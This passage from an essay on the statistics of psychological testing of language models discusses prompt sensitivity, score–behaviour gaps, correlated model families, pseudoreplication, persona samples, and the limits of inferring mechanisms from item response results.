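| Change | Result |
|---|---|
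| Items rephrased with the same meaning | Most models were about as consistent as people |
| Colon or question mark after "Your answer" | Most models kept at least 75% of their answers |
| Answer options in reverse order | Consistency dropped sharply, to 19% in the worst case |

For the first comparison, 150 Americans answered both the original and the rephrased items. Their answers are a useful baseline because people also change some of their answers when a statement changes slightly. But the standard was lenient, because a model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among the human participants.

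*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) separates such effects more systematically by combining five versions of each of four prompt components into 625 prompts for every item and persona. The item wording can then change from "Is talkative" to "Often talks a great deal" while the option labels stay the same, or vice versa.

Jung and colleagues also compared the scores with behaviour. If the sexism questionnaire works for models, those with higher scores should write more sexist reference letters, and those with higher racism scores should recommend worse neighbourhoods to Black users. The scores did not match behaviour, and some correlations were negative, yet the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. Stability under rephrasing therefore doesn't show that a test measures the intended property. Likewise, a probe that gives steady readings across paraphrases may not measure what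 it is meant to. A questionnaire written for language models may not solve the problem, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also found a mismatch between such a questionnaire and behaviour.

### How many test takers are there?

With 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so Jung and colleagues could detect only strong relationships between scores and behaviour. The models are also related; 11 of the 13 in the earlier version belong to the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

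Related models share training data and often a base model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of test takers is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of models, m is the size of each family and r is the correlation between the errors of two models in a family. One hundred models in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 27 independent ones. For a question that half of the models answer correctly, the smallest shift in difficulty that reaches significance would rise from about 0.55 logits to about 1.07. A test that assumes 100 independent models would flag many shifts between those values without good reason. The problem is less serious if family members deviate in the same way under both wordings, because the shared deviation then cancels.

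Repeated runs of one model count as a single test taker. A thousand runs on one question give a precise estimate of that model's chance of answering correctly, but no information about other models. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating such answers as independent, which makes results look more significant than they are. Lin recommends averaging over the repeated answers or using a multilevel model that explicitly represents the clusters of repeated answers.

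The same care applies to prompt variants. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias tests, creates 54 variants of each prompt and generates 25 answers to each variant. Its significance tests treat these 1,350 answers per prompt as dependent. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray account for dependence between different benchmark prompts by grouping similar ones and estimating performance with a hierarchical model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the estimates' average error by 4% to 73%.

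Some researchers create variation by asking a model to answer in the role of many different people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete a 68-item survey. The simulated respondents used a narrower range of the answer scale than real ones. For a questionnaire on engagement at work, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared each model's factor loadings with the human ones, first with the items matched correctly and then with them shuffled. For 10 of the 37 models, the correct order gave no better match than the shuffled ones. When all the loadings are high, any order of items gives a good match, so without this control, similar loadings are weak evidence of metric invariance.

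Personas give a factor analysis some variation, but the correlations then describe how one model portrays differences between people. The 263 personas are not a sample of 263 individuals, because the same model plays them all. This sampling problem is also why Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis. They treat each model as one individual, and it is unclear what a proper sample of such individuals would be.

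### From answers to mechanisms

The latent variable in an item response model summarizes differences between test takers. Larger models with more training tend to do better on most questions, which is enough to produce a single dominant ability in the data. The usual item response analysis compares many models, while a claim about mechanism concerns one, so this result doesn't show that any one model contains a component that represents the ability, or that all models use the same method.

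The absence of DIF doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same. GPT-2 small, for example, uses different circuits for the two name orders of IOI sentences. A question may also show DIF without involving a new mechanism, because the translator made a mistake or the tokenizer split an important word into unfamiliar pieces. Inside the model, a weaker signal, a shifted baseline and a different component can all lower the chance of a right answer by the same amount, so a shift in difficulty can't show which level of invariance has failed. Lin therefore requires evidence from interventions, such as patching or disabling components, for claims about how a model works internally.

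DIF results can still help researchers choose which questions to use in intervention experiments. A researcher could run the model several times on each question in both wordings and pick the questions whose success rates shift by more than the overall difference between the wordings. Patching experiments on these questions, and on equally difficult ones that didn't shift, would show whether the two sets depend on different components. The repeated runs would support a claim about that one model without requiring a sample of other models.
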